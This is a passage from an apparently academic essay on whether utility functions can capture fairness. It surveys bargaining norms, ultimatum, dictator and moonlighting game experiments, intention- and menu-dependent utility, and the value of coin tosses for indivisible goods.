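None of these accounts explains why a society has one norm and not another. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, proposes that societies may tend towards the division that costs least to enforce. In Tatur's example, Ann and Ben can make something worth $1, but either can steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. Without trust, both try to steal first and nobody finishes the work. A norm can prevent this if a thief would suffer enough for breaking it, either from punishment by others or, if people have internalised the norm, from anxiety.

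If the norm gives each of them 50 cents, a cost of 10 cents is enough to deter theft. If the norm gives Ann 70 and Ben 30, Ben gains 30 cents by stealing, so the cost must be at least 30 cents. The even split therefore needs the weakest enforcement. If stealing takes Ben 5 cents' worth of effort and Ann none, the division that needs the weakest enforcement gives Ann 52.5 cents and Ben 47.5.

Other kinds of enforcement lead to other bargaining rules. Suppose anyone who tries to take more than their share fails with a fixed probability and then gets nothing. People who risk this might as well try to take everything, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky division needs the lowest probability of failure to deter them. If larger grabs are more likely to fail, and the risk rises at least as fast as the size of the grab, the Nash division needs the least enforcement instead.

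The difference matters when the players have different attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann's utility equals her money, while Ben is more cautious and his utility equals the square root of his. If theft carries a fixed cost, each gets 50 cents. If theft has a fixed chance of failing, Ann gets about 62 cents, and if that chance rises with the amount grabbed, she gets about 67 cents. Ben is less willing to gamble, so he settles for a smaller share when theft might fail.

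Utilities alone therefore don't determine the division in this theory, but utilities together with a society's means of enforcement can. This helps explain how one division is selected without treating the norm as a value. However, Tatur doesn't address whether and when such norms form, and under the theory, a community has no reason to abandon a burdensome norm that everyone already expects. Internalised norms also affect the utilities themselves. If Ben would feel anxious about stealing even when nobody could find out, his utility function has to represent that anxiety.

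### Telling a convention from a value

Beliefs and a desire for money are enough to explain Roth and Schoumaker's result. So Ann's utility function can describe her values completely without predicting whether she gets 20 tickets or 50, because that also depends on what she and Ben expect of each other.

Researchers can test whether a norm is also a value by looking at what people will give up to follow it when they gain nothing by doing so. The three accounts differ about two such situations.

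| Would a person pay to follow the norm? | Others follow it and think one should, but nobody will find out | Nobody follows it or expects anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Binmore | No, once habit has faded | No |
| Bicchieri | Yes, if the person cares enough about the norm | No |
| Heath | Yes, if the person accepts the rule | Possibly, if the person still accepts the rule |

Some evidence concerns norms that others still follow. People in dictator games give money away although nobody can refuse their offers, and in Henrich's second round they gave more in societies that relied more on markets. Henrich also found that the link between markets and offers in the ultimatum game stayed the same after allowing for how readily local responders rejected low offers, so fear of rejection doesn't seem to explain it.

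In another of these games, a third player watched a dictator divide a sum with someone else. The third player had received half as much money as the dictator had to divide, and could pay a fifth of their own money to have the dictator fined three times the payment. The game was anonymous and played only once, so paying brought no material return, but many people were willing to pay. Some may have acted from habit or to impress the researcher.

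Evidence about norms that people have stopped following is scarcer. In a 2009 study, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told dictators either what most earlier dictators had done or what most of them thought one should do. When the two conflicted, dictators' choices followed what they believed others did, and what they believed others approved of made no significant difference. This supports the view that people's willingness to follow a norm is conditional. But the dictators knew that at least some others had shared, so the study doesn't show that nobody would follow a norm alone. In a stricter test, researchers would truthfully tell people that nobody else had followed the norm or expected them to, keep their choices secret, and see who still gave up money to follow it.

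A preference can be a real value even if its content is set by convention. Henrich's statistical model predicts that the most common choice for a third party in a community of 50 people is to punish no offers, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish every offer below half. If people in the larger community pay to punish because they care about the rule, their utility functions have to include it, even though they might have cared about a different rule if they had grown up elsewhere.

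## The same offer with different alternatives

If Ben rejects an 8–2 split only because he dislikes unequal payoffs, he should reject it whatever else Ann could have offered him. Experimenters can test this by keeping the offer the same and changing Ann's alternatives. If Ben's reply changes, neither inequity aversion nor any other preference that concerns only who ends up with what can fully explain it.

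### Four small ultimatum games

The best-known test is in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003). In each of its four games, the proposer chose between two offers. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other, with the proposer's share first, was 5–5, 2–8, 8–2 again, or 10–0, depending on the game. Forty-five pairs played all four games. Responders decided in advance how to reply to each offer, so the experimenters learned every responder's reply to 8–2 even when the proposer chose the other offer. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* gives the full counts.

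| Proposer's other option | Proposers who chose 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 14 of 45 | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| 2–8 | 33 of 45 | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| 8–2 | no real choice | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| 10–0 | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 (9%) |

Responders were about five times as likely to reject 8–2 when the proposer could have split the points evenly as when the only alternative was to keep everything. Proposers had good reason to consider this. When the alternative was an even split, offering 8–2 earned them 4.4 points on average, less than the 5 points from the even split, which nobody rejected. When the alternative was 2–8, offering 8–2 earned them 5.9 points on average, while offering 2–8 earned about 2.

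No utility function over narrow outcomes can explain these replies. Twenty responders rejected 8–2 in the 5–5 game and only four did so in the 10–0 game, so at least 16 of the 45 must have rejected it in the first and accepted it in the second. Because a narrow function gives each division only one number, it can fit those responders only if 8–2 and 0–0 are worth the same to them. Indifference or occasional mistakes could make a responder's replies differ between games, but neither gives a reason to reject more often in the 5–5 game.

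Capraro and colleagues argue that other decision rules, such as minimizing regret or considering only the worst possible result, also fail to explain people's behavior in many experiments when applied to payoffs alone.

This is an unusual kind of menu dependence, because the responder's own options never change. In all four games, a responder who faces 8–2 can have 2 points or nothing. The proposer's menu changes, which changes what the responder can infer about the proposer from the offer.

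People's judgements of kindness follow the same order. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone divides 10 francs with them, and to rate how kind each division would be from −100 to +100. An 8–2 split was rated −71 on average when the other person could also have chosen 5–5 or 2–8, and −48 when the only alternative was 2–8. The rating was −32 when there was no alternative, and −9 when the alternatives were 9–1 and 10–0. No money depended on the answers, but they suggest that responders were more forgiving in the 2–8 game than in the 5–5 game because few people think someone is obliged to take the small share.

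### A person or a pair of dice

Another way to separate an offer from the intention behind it is to let chance make the offer. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, did this with the moonlighting game. Ann and Ben start with 12 points each, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. Ann can take up to 6 points from Ben or give him up to 6, and the experimenter triples whatever she gives. Ben can then reward her by sending her up to 18 points, or punish her by paying up to 6 points to reduce her payoff by three times that amount.

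In 33 pairs, the first player chose the move. In another 23 pairs, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of the second player to determine the move. The dice matched the frequencies with which people had chosen each move in an earlier experiment, because people may resent a random device they think is unfair. Second players in both groups saw these frequencies.

| First player's move | Average effect of the reply on the first player, when a person chose | The same, when dice chose |
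|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 points | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Neither gives nor takes | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gives 6 points | +6.6 | +1.4 |

When dice determined the first player's move, the second players' median response to each move was to neither reward nor punish. Thirty percent of second players never rewarded or punished at all, whereas every second player did so at least once when the first player chose the move.

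The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts the same replies in both groups. Suppose Ann has taken 6 points from Ben, so she has 18 and he has 6. Each point Ben uses to punish Ann takes 3 from her, which narrows the gap between them by 2. He gains from punishing if his α is above one half, and he should continue until both have nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's original proportions, 40 percent of people would do this and another 30 percent would be indifferent. At least a quarter of second players imposed the maximum punishment when a person had chosen to take the points, but no more than about a quarter punished at all when the choice was made by dice.

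The outcome still seems to have had some effect. Second players' average replies to moves chosen by dice became more favourable as the moves became more generous, although this trend was only weakly significant. In the ultimatum games, 8 of 45 responders rejected the 8–2 offer even when the proposer had no alternative. A function that depends only on intentions would therefore also be incomplete.

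In a 1995 ultimatum game study, Sally Blount compared human and random proposers and also found that people punish less when nobody intended the offer. Falk and colleagues credit Blount with giving the random offers the same distribution as the human ones, but they object to two features of the study. When the offers came from people, participants made decisions as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, so unlike participants facing random offers, they had considered the offer from the proposer's side. In another version, participants were meant to believe that other people made the offers, but the experimenters made them, and some participants may have guessed this. Neither objection shows that Blount's conclusion was wrong, and the moonlighting experiment, which has neither problem, supports it.

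The evidence on rewards is more divided. Four earlier studies found that intentions had little or no effect on how people repay kindness. Falk and colleagues offer several possible reasons. In three of the studies, repaying a kindness greatly increased the players' total payoff, so people may have repaid it to raise the total, whether or not the kindness was intended. In three of the four, first players could be more or less generous but couldn't do harm, which may have made their intentions hard to see. In the moonlighting game, by contrast, rewards leave the total unchanged and first players can do real harm.

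The moonlighting experiment may exaggerate the effect of intentions, because second players stated a reply to every possible move before they knew the actual one. A referee suggested that people may become angry about an unlucky dice roll only once they have lost.

### Dictators who can take or leave

The available options affect choices even in a dictator game, where the person choosing has nobody else's intentions to judge. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied the options of nearly 200 dictators. In one version, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. Capraro and colleagues report that about 70 percent gave something, with a peak at $2.50, which leaves both with $7.50. In another version, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient. The peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing,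 but only 20 percent took the dollar.

If dictators had a fixed ranking of the possible divisions, a new option could attract some of them but could not change how the rest chose among the old ones. The share who gave something would then have fallen by at most 20 percentage points, and the share who neither gave nor took would not have risen. Some dictators evidently preferred giving to keeping when those were the only options, but preferred keeping to giving when they could also take.

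Two later studies, by Nicholas Bardsley and by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, produced similar results, so the effect is fairly secure, but its explanation is less certain. Dictators may want to avoid being as greedy as the game allows, and keeping their own $10 looks less greedy when they could have taken more. They may also treat the list of options as a hint about what the experimenter considers normal. In that case, the new option changes their beliefs but perhaps not their values.

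A related experiment, the "take" frame, has produced less consistent results. The possible final divisions are the same as in an ordinary dictator game, but the money starts with the recipient or is shared equally, and the dictator decides how much to take. Two studies found that dictators were more generous in this version, but Capraro and colleagues list four others that did not. The negative results don't count against List's finding, which came from adding a division that was previously impossible.

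Some people will pay to get out of a dictator game. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* by Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), dictators first decided how to divide $10 with a recipient. They then learned that they could leave with $9 instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear of the game. About a third left. When the recipient would not have learned of the game either way, almost nobody left.

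Leaving is puzzling because the dictators could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. Anyone who likes money should prefer keeping $10 to leaving, and anyone who cares even slightly about the recipient should prefer giving them $1. A narrow function could fit this choice by ranking $9 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient above every division in the game. But a person with that function would have to dislike both a tenth dollar for themselves and a first dollar for the recipient, and lose these dislikes when the recipient cannot find out.

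### The same options in different words

Renaming an option without changing it can also affect how often people choose it. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, responders refused at different rates depending on what a refusal was called. Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated at different rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether it was called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the two choices were labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or A and B.

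Label effects are a problem for wide outcomes as well as narrow ones, because the procedure, the alternatives and the proposer's intentions all stay the same when only a label changes. A defender of wide outcomes can reply that players infer from the label which norm applies. A player who learns that the game is about community may expect more cooperation and think that others expect it too. This reply is plausible for the name of a game played with someone else. But labels such as "more fair" also affected the choice between equal and unequal payoffs for three people. The reply is weaker there, because one person decides alone and nobody else's behaviour affects the result.

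### Utility that depends on intentions

Economists have responded to these results by changing what a utility function depends on. Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people value being kind to those who are kind to them, and unkind to those who are not. He measures Ann's kindness to Ben by comparing what she gives him with the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given him, leaving out wasteful options. Ben's utility is his own payoff plus the product of her kindness to him and his kindness to her. If both are negative, the product is positive, so Ben gains by answering unkindness with unkindness.

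A simplified version for games with successive moves, along lines later developed by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, shows how this works. In the 5–5 game, Ann can give Ben 2 or 5 points, and the midpoint is 3.5. Offering 2 therefore has a kindness of −1.5. If Ben rejects, he costs Ann 8 points, a kindness of −8. Rejecting is worth

*k* × (−1.5) × (−8) = 12*k*

to him, where *k* measures how much he cares about reciprocity. Accepting is worth 2, so he rejects if *k* is above one sixth. In the 10–0 game the midpoint is 1, so the same offer is kind and he accepts it.

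Using the midpoint gives wrong predictions in the other two games. When Ann's alternative is 2–8, the midpoint is 5 and her kindness is −3, so Ben should reject more readily than in the 5–5 game, but responders rejected less often. When she has no alternative, her kindness is zero and nobody should reject, but 18 percent did.

Falk and Fischbacher's own theory addresses both failures. They measure Ann's kindness by the difference between Ben's payoff and hers, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For the 8–2 offer, the difference is −6 whatever her alternatives were. The factor is 1 if Ann could have made a friendlier offer without falling behind Ben. If she had no friendlier offer, the factor is ε, a constant specific to Ben that measures how much he minds inequality nobody intended.

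| Proposer's other option | Rejections of 8–2 | Kindness by the midpoint | Kindness in Falk and Fischbacher's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2–8 | 27% | −3 | −6ε |
| 8–2 | 18% | 0 | −6ε |
| 10–0 | 9% | +1 | −6ε |

This theory correctly distinguishes the 5–5 game from the others and allows for some rejections in those games. It also fits the moonlighting results, where people responded weakly to moves decided by dice. But it gives the last three games the same value, although rejections fell from 27 to 9 percent across them.

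The model in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* fits all four games more closely. The weight Ben puts on Ann's payoff rises or falls with the difference between her offer and what he feels entitled to. The estimated entitlement is 2.5 points when the alternative is 5–5, 1.9 when it is 2–8, 1.6 when there is none and 1.3 when it is 10–0. These estimates reproduce the acceptance rates almost exactly, apart from one responder excluded for rejecting 8 points. However, the model has eight parameters and only eight acceptance rates to fit. It shows that a utility function can describe the replies, but predicting replies in a fifth game would first require knowing what responders feel entitled to there.

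David Levine, and Charness and Rabin, took another approach, in which Ben cares about what kind of person Ann is. If she chooses 8–2 over 5–5, he infers that she is selfish and puts less weight on her payoff. If a dice roll determines the split, he learns nothing about her. His utility function then depends on the payoffs and a fact about Ann, which is a modest addition to an outcome defined only by payoffs.

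Intentions are a larger addition, because they depend on what Ann expected. When she offered 2 points, she meant Ben to have 2 if she expected him to accept, and nothing if she expected him to refuse. Ben's utility therefore depends on what he believes she expected. We can partly preserve the usual separation of beliefs from utilities by treating Ann's expectation as an unknown fact about how the outcome came about, and having Ben assign probabilities to what she might have expected.

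Even then, the same payoffs and tastes can support different behaviour. Falk and colleagues give an example from the moonlighting game. Suppose Ben believes that Ann expects him to spend 6 points on punishing her if she takes 5, but not to punish her if she takes 6. He would then end up with 1 point if she takes 5 and 6 points if she takes 6, so taking 5 shows the worse intention, which in turn justifies the punishment. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory this can be an equilibrium, and so can the more natural pattern in which people punish larger thefts more. So a utility function can include reciprocity and still not determine which equilibrium people play. They would have to settle that by some shared idea of which acts are unkind.

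### Utility over menus

Paying to leave a dictator game suggests that people care about which options they face, as well as which one they choose. *Ashamed to be Selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2008) models someone who picks a menu of allocations in private, then picks one of them while the recipient can observe the choice. This person is entirely selfish in private, but feels shame when observed choosing anything less fair than the fairest option on the menu.

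In their main example, the fairness of an allocation is the product of the two payoffs, and shame is half the difference in fairness between the fairest option and the chosen one. With $10 to divide in whole dollars, the fairest option is 5–5, with a fairness of 25. A dictator who keeps everything has a shame of 12.5 and so a utility of 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. The best choice is to keep $6 and give $4, which has a fairness of 24, a shame of 0.5 and a utility of 5.5. Leaving the game with $9 involves no shame and has a utility of 9, so the dictator would much rather leave than play and give away $4.

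Here an extra option can make a menu worse, which is impossible in standard theory because the person is free to ignore the option. A menu whose only allocation is $10 for oneself and $1 for the recipient is worth 10. Adding the option of $4 and $3, which is fairer by this measure, lowers the menu's value to 9, even though the person still chooses the first allocation.

The product is the same formula as in Nash's bargaining rule. Dillenberger and Sadowski derive it from assumptions about what a person considers fair, mainly that how much one player's payoff contributes to fairness can be judged without knowing the other's. In its general form, the formula multiplies two functions, one for each payoff. These functions reflect the person's private idea of fairness, so two people may consider different divisions fairest. Here the formula is part of one person's utility function and measures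 what that person is ashamed of, whereas in Nash's rule it determines what two people will agree on.

The model explains why some dictators leave, but it implies that too many would. Anyone who gives away at least $1 keeps at most $9 and may also feel some shame, so should do at least as well by leaving. Yet Koch and Normann's *Giving in dictator games* reports that in the version where recipients would learn of the game, 70 percent of dictators had chosen to give something before they heard of the exit. Since only about a third left, many of those who had chosen to give must have stayed. Some probably cared about the recipient, and others may have felt committed to the decision they had already made.

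The model also doesn't explain the effect of the take option. In this model, only the fairest option on the menu causes shame. Taking a dollar from someone who already has less isn't the fairest option in List's game, so adding it should change nothing. To explain List's result, the function would have to depend on the worst available option as well.

A utility function over menus still represents consistent preferences. But the value of getting $9 while the other person gets nothing depends on what one turned down. The outcome has to include the rejected options and whether anyone was watching.

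### Utility over descriptions

Capraro and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a utility function should depend on how the available actions are described. They argue that people have moral preferences, meaning preferences for doing what they think is right, and that the words for an action affect whether it seems right. They suggest that computational linguistics could help to estimate such functions, since researchers in that field already measure how positive or negative a piece of text is.

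This proposal covers wording effects that the other models leave out. A responder can assign different numbers to "rejecting the offer" and "reducing the proposer's payoff", even though they are the same act. Researchers would have to measure the moral force of the words separately, for example by asking other people to rate them, because inferring it from the choices would let them fit any result. Outside the laboratory, they would also have to find out which words a person has in mind, since most actions can be described in many ways and no experimenter has set the wording.

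A utility function over descriptions still assigns numbers, but it largely gives up assigning them to outcomes, even wide ones. It may predict behaviour well, but it is a doubtful account of what people value. A responder who rejects 8–2 when the proposer could have offered 5–5, but accepts it when the alternative was 10–0, can give a reason for the difference and will probably stand by it. Someone who accepts an offer under one label and refuses it under another may well want to change one of those choices after seeing the labels side by side. If so, the wording influenced the choice but isn't something the person cares about. If not, the label probably drew attention to something that does matter to them, such as whether refusing is a protest or an act of spite, which a wide outcome could include.

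## Tossing a coin for a prize that cannot be divided

When dice set the first player's move in the moonlighting game, second players mostly left the result unchanged, because nobody had intended it. People also use random devices deliberately, to be fair. Suppose a mother has one treat that she can't divide, and her children Ann and Ben want it equally and have equal claims to it. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them.

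No utility function over narrow outcomes can represent this preference. Let *v* be the utility of Ann getting the treat. The mother is indifferent between the children, so Ben getting it is also worth *v*, and the toss is worth

½*v* + ½*v* = *v*.

The independence axiom gives the same result without numbers. If the mother thinks Ben getting the treat is exactly as good as Ann getting it, then replacing Ann with Ben on one side of the coin can't make the toss better than giving Ann the treat outright. If she slightly favours Ann, the toss is worse than giving Ann the treat.

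Adding a dislike of inequality to the function doesn't help, because one child ends up with the treat and the other with nothing whether the mother or the coin chooses. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that five leading models of fairness can't represent a concern for equal chances if we extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities. The five include the models of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, and Charness and Rabin.

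### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The case comes from a dispute about how a society should choose. In 1955 John Harsanyi considered individuals and a society whose preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He proved that if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that the theorem depends on uncertainty. Society has to rank both final outcomes and prospects, which give chances of those outcomes.

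Suppose the treat is worth 1 to whichever child gets it, missing it is worth 0, and both children count equally. The sum is 1 whether Ann gets it, Ben gets it, or they toss for it (½ + ½). Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both children a chance. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond argued that a case like this refutes Harsanyi's view. The economist Mark Machina used the version with a mother and a treat in 1989.

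Harsanyi's side has a strong argument against preferring the toss. If the coin lands heads, the result is no better than if the mother had chosen to give Ann the treat, and if it lands tails, it is no better than if she had chosen Ben. It is hard to see how the toss can then be better overall. Bradley and Stefánsson reply in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that this comparison leaves out the children's chances. The toss gives each child a chance of one half, whereas if the mother chooses, one child has a chance of 1 and the other has none. Someone who doesn't care which child gets the treat may still care how the chances are spread between them.

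### Why the toss might have no value of its own

A defender of Harsanyi can also keep the axiom and explain why tossing a coin seems right. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) offers three explanations.

First, the children may care about the procedure. Ben may mind losing a toss less than being passed over, and Ann may enjoy the treat more if Ben had a chance to win it. In that case, a public toss leaves both of them better off than if their mother simply chose, so she has an ordinary reason to prefer it. Peitler suggests setting this reason aside by imagining that she tosses the coin in secret.

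The toss may also be only a tie-breaker. An indifferent mother has to pick a child somehow, and a coin is an obvious way, but if that is her only reason for tossing it, she should be just as willing to name a child herself. Finally, a coin stops a biased person from favouring one side. Peitler leaves this reason out because a theory of how an arbitrator should decide can assume that the arbitrator is unbiased.

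Peitler doubts that people who set these reasons aside would still give up the axioms for a coin toss. Peitler also suggests that fairness may mean giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't require equal results, and cites as support an American Arbitration Association report that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. That figure is weak evidence about equal claimants, since the two sides of a legal dispute rarely have equally good cases.

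These explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who only needs to break a tie shouldn't pay for a coin, because choosing a child directly is free. Someone who tosses only for the claimants' feelings should lose interest if the claimants will never find out about the toss. But a person who worries about their own bias may want even a secret toss, and may pay for it, so these two tests can't distinguish that worry from a concern for equal chances.

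### Experiments with fair and unfair draws

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied lotteries in two bargaining games. The first was a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two players gain by agreeing on one of two arrangements but prefer different ones. One player proposed an arrangement, and the other accepted or rejected it. In some games the proposer could also suggest an equal division, and in others an unbiased lottery. The patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar in both cases, so the lottery was an acceptable substitute for equal division.

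Accepting a fair lottery is not in itself evidence against a utility function over narrow outcomes. Suppose Ben has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, and a lottery will give him either 2 or 8 of 10 coins with equal probability. Getting 2 is worth −4 to him and getting 8 is worth 4.4, so the lottery is worth 0.2, slightly more than the 0 he gets by rejecting it.

In the second game, a random draw determined the offer, and responders accepted an unequal result more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased. This is harder to explain, because a utility function over narrow outcomes gives an unequal division the same value whatever the odds were. Intentions can't easily explain it either, because no person chose the offer. Bolton and colleagues report that no existing model of fairness or reciprocity captured their results, and that they had to extend the Bolton–Ockenfels model afterwards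 to fit them.

Chances also matter when they determine who gets the stronger role. *Everyone Wants a Chance* (Grimalda, Kar and Proto, 2012) compared ultimatum games in which both players were equally likely to become the proposer with games in which their chances were increasingly unequal. Responders accepted a given offer less often as the chances became more unequal, and proposers offered more as a result.

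Other experiments test whether people choose to randomize. *Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito 2013) describes an experiment by Philipp Kircher and colleagues in which 60 people could keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide. Only a quarter chose the lottery. But under expected utility, people should choose it only if keeping the euro and giving it away are exactly equally good to them, which is unlikely for a quarter of the group.

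*Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?* (Schmidt and Trautmann, 2019) reports an experiment closer to the mother's problem. In each group of three, one person decided which of the other two received €8 and which received €2. The decider had €5 and knew only the recipients' answers to five political questions. Recipients could then pay a little to raise or lower the decider's earnings.

When deciders had to choose who got the €8, 25 of the 28 who were politically closer to one recipient chose that person. In another version, deciders set each recipient's chance of getting the money, and the recipients learned the result but not the chances. Of 27 deciders with a closer recipient, only five made either recipient certain to win. Nearly half chose equal chances, and the closer recipient's average chance was 62 percent.

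A decider who maximizes expected utility over narrow outcomes and even slightly prefers the closer recipient should give that person a 100 percent chance. Intermediate chances make sense only for someone who is exactly indifferent or who cares about the chances themselves. The recipients' feelings are a weak explanation for intermediate chances, because the recipients never learned the chances. Bias is a better explanation, since deciders who had to name a recipient said in a questionnaire that the political answers had influenced them, although they hadn't meant to favour anyone.

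A third version allowed 40 deciders to hand the decision to a public fifty-fifty draw.

| Price of the draw | Deciders who chose it |
|---|---|
| Free | 70% |
| €0.50 | 32.5% |
| €1 | 20% |

A fifth of deciders would pay €1 for a random draw. The wish to break a tie can't explain this, but fear of punishment might. On average, though, deciders who named a recipient expected the recipients' rewards and punishments to cancel out, and those whose groups had an automatic random draw expected a net reward of only €0.25. The deciders who paid seem to have valued the draw for another reason, unless they were unusually worried about punishment or thought that paying would impress the recipients.

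The fall in demand shows that most deciders didn't value the draw much, but some also found a substitute for it. Deciders had to state a choice for every price before learning which one applied, and 22.5 percent of them took the draw when it was free and named a different recipient at each of the two higher prices. This gave the recipients roughly equal chances at no cost, although the recipients couldn't see that.

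Other results are less favourable to Diamond's view. Deciders rated the fairness of an automatic random draw at 4.0 on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), which is neutral, though well above the 2.5 they gave their own choices. Almost 30 percent of deciders who were equally close to their recipients still gave one of them a somewhat better chance. Schmidt and Trautmann conclude that random allocation may be less convincing in practice than theories of fair procedure predict.

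People also seem to want more from a procedure than equal chances. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), one player decided whether the other could reject the division of $10. A player who wants only money, or who has a particular division in mind, does best to keep full control. But 33 of 54 people recruited online and 26 of 52 students gave the other player the right to reject. A player who plans to offer half risks little by giving up control, so this is weak evidence about how much people value a say. It does suggest that a utility function covering only payoffs and chances would leave out part of procedural fairness.

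### Functions that put a value on chances

If equal chances matter, a utility function has to reflect them. Bradley and Stefánsson propose that a chance of a good can be worth more than a proportional share of the good's value. Suppose the mother values each child's chance at the square root of its probability. Naming a child gives one child a certainty and the other no chance, which is worth 1 + 0 = 1. Tossing the coin gives each child a half chance, which is worth √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. Bradley and Stefánsson claim only that rationality permits valuing chances this way. They leave open whether to reject the rule that preferring the toss violates or to make the chances part of the outcome.

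Fudenberg and Levine show that the conflict with independence is widespread. Suppose Ann likes 8 coins for herself and 5 for Ben at least as much as 7 each. She faces a toss in which heads gives her 1,000 coins and Ben nothing, and she can choose either of those two divisions for tails. She may prefer 7 each on tails, because Ben does so badly on heads. Independence rules this out because the result on heads is the same whatever she chooses, so it shouldn't affect how she ranks the two divisions.

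One way to allow for such preferences is to average each person's payoff first and then apply the inequality-averse function to the averages. A toss for the treat then counts as half a treat each, which is equal. But this method doesn't account for inequality after the coin lands. Suppose one toss gives Ann and Ben a treat each on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives Ann a treat on heads and Ben a treat on tails. Each child's average payoff is the same in both tosses, so the function ranks them equally, although many people would prefer the first because the children always end up equal.

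Saito's function combines both concerns. If *U* is a Fehr–Schmidt function, the value of a lottery is

δ × (*U* of the average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (average *U* of the actual payoffs),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal chances. With a δ of 0, this is ordinary expected utility. With a δ of 1, only the average payoffs matter.

| Function | Can a toss beat naming someone? | Can a shared fate beat opposite fates? | What it gives up |
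|---|---|---|---|
| Average the utilities of the results | No | Yes | any concern for equal chances |
| Apply the function to average payoffs | Yes | No | independence, and any concern for equal results |
| Saito's combination | Yes | Yes | independence, and a ranking of one's own risks that ignores other people |

The last drawback in the table concerns personal risk. We would normally expect Ann to be able to choose between two gambles with her own money without knowing what Ben will get. Fudenberg and Levine prove that nobody can both do this and prefer shared fates to opposite ones, at least if their preferences are transitive and don't change when heads and tails are swapped. A person who cares about both kinds of fairness therefore has no attitude to personal risk that is separate from what others get.

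Saito keeps a weaker independence axiom, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same equal division, such as 3 coins each, can't change how a person ranks them. An equal division puts nobody ahead, so adding it can't reverse who expects to do better. Under another axiom, a person must like one lottery at least as much as another if it is at least as good in both its chances and its results.

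We can apply the function to Saito's example of a man who finds one Super Bowl ticket and can keep it or toss a coin for it with his brother. Let the ticket be worth 1 and suppose that he has an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. Keeping it is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The toss gives each brother half a ticket on average, which is worth 0.5. But its results are worth 0.4 if he wins and −1 if he loses, an average of −0.3. The whole toss is therefore worth

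0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ),

which is more than 0.4 only if δ is above 0.875. He has to care almost entirely about chances, because otherwise the thought of losing puts him off. Of Fehr and Schmidt's original four types, the 60 percent who mind inequality least would keep the ticket whatever their δ. The function can accommodate the quarter who randomized in Kircher's experiment, but only if most of the people who dislike inequality strongly enough also have a very high δ.

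The mother can prefer the toss with much less weight on equal chances, since she gives up nothing by tossing. Suppose she values a division at the total number of treats minus the gap between the children. One treat for Ann and none for Ben is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, while half each is worth 1. The toss is worth δ, the weight she puts on equal chances, so she prefers it to naming a child if δ is above zero.

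### Nash's rule and the coin toss

Ann and Ben face a bargaining problem if they have to agree on who gets the treat and neither gets it without an agreement. A lottery that gives Ann the treat with probability *p* is worth *p* to her and 1 − *p* to Ben. The product of their gains, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0 if either is certain to win and largest when *p* is one half. Nash's rule, which maximizes this product, therefore selects the coin toss, and so does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

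Ann and Ben each want only the treat and prefer a half chance to none, so this doesn't require either of them to value fairness or violate any axiom. The conflict arises when a third person, such as their mother or an arbitrator, uses the rule to decide which option is best. Peitler points out that this person would strictly prefer a mixture of two options to each of them, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. Peitler therefore calls both rules irrational as guides for an arbitrator.

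Peitler's alternative is an axiom called no benefit of randomization. It requires that if a rule picks an agreement when lotteries are impossible, that agreement is still among its picks when lotteries become possible. Together with several better-known axioms, this leads to the relative utilitarian rule, which sets each player's utility at 0 for disagreement and 1 for their best possible agreement, then picks whatever has the largest sum.

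For the treat, the sum is 1 whether Ann gets it, Ben gets it or they hold a lottery with any odds. The rule also does not decide the earlier choice between X, worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and Y, worth 2 to each. After rescaling, X is worth 1 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, and Y is worth 0.5 to Ann and 1 to Ben, so X, Y and every lottery between them tie at 1.5. An arbitrator can break the tie by tossing a coin, as Peitler allows. But two bargainers without an arbitrator would still have to settle on one of the tied agreements, which they rank in opposite orders. In both examples, making the rule consistent with expected utility does not solve the selection problem.

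### Wanting to toss again

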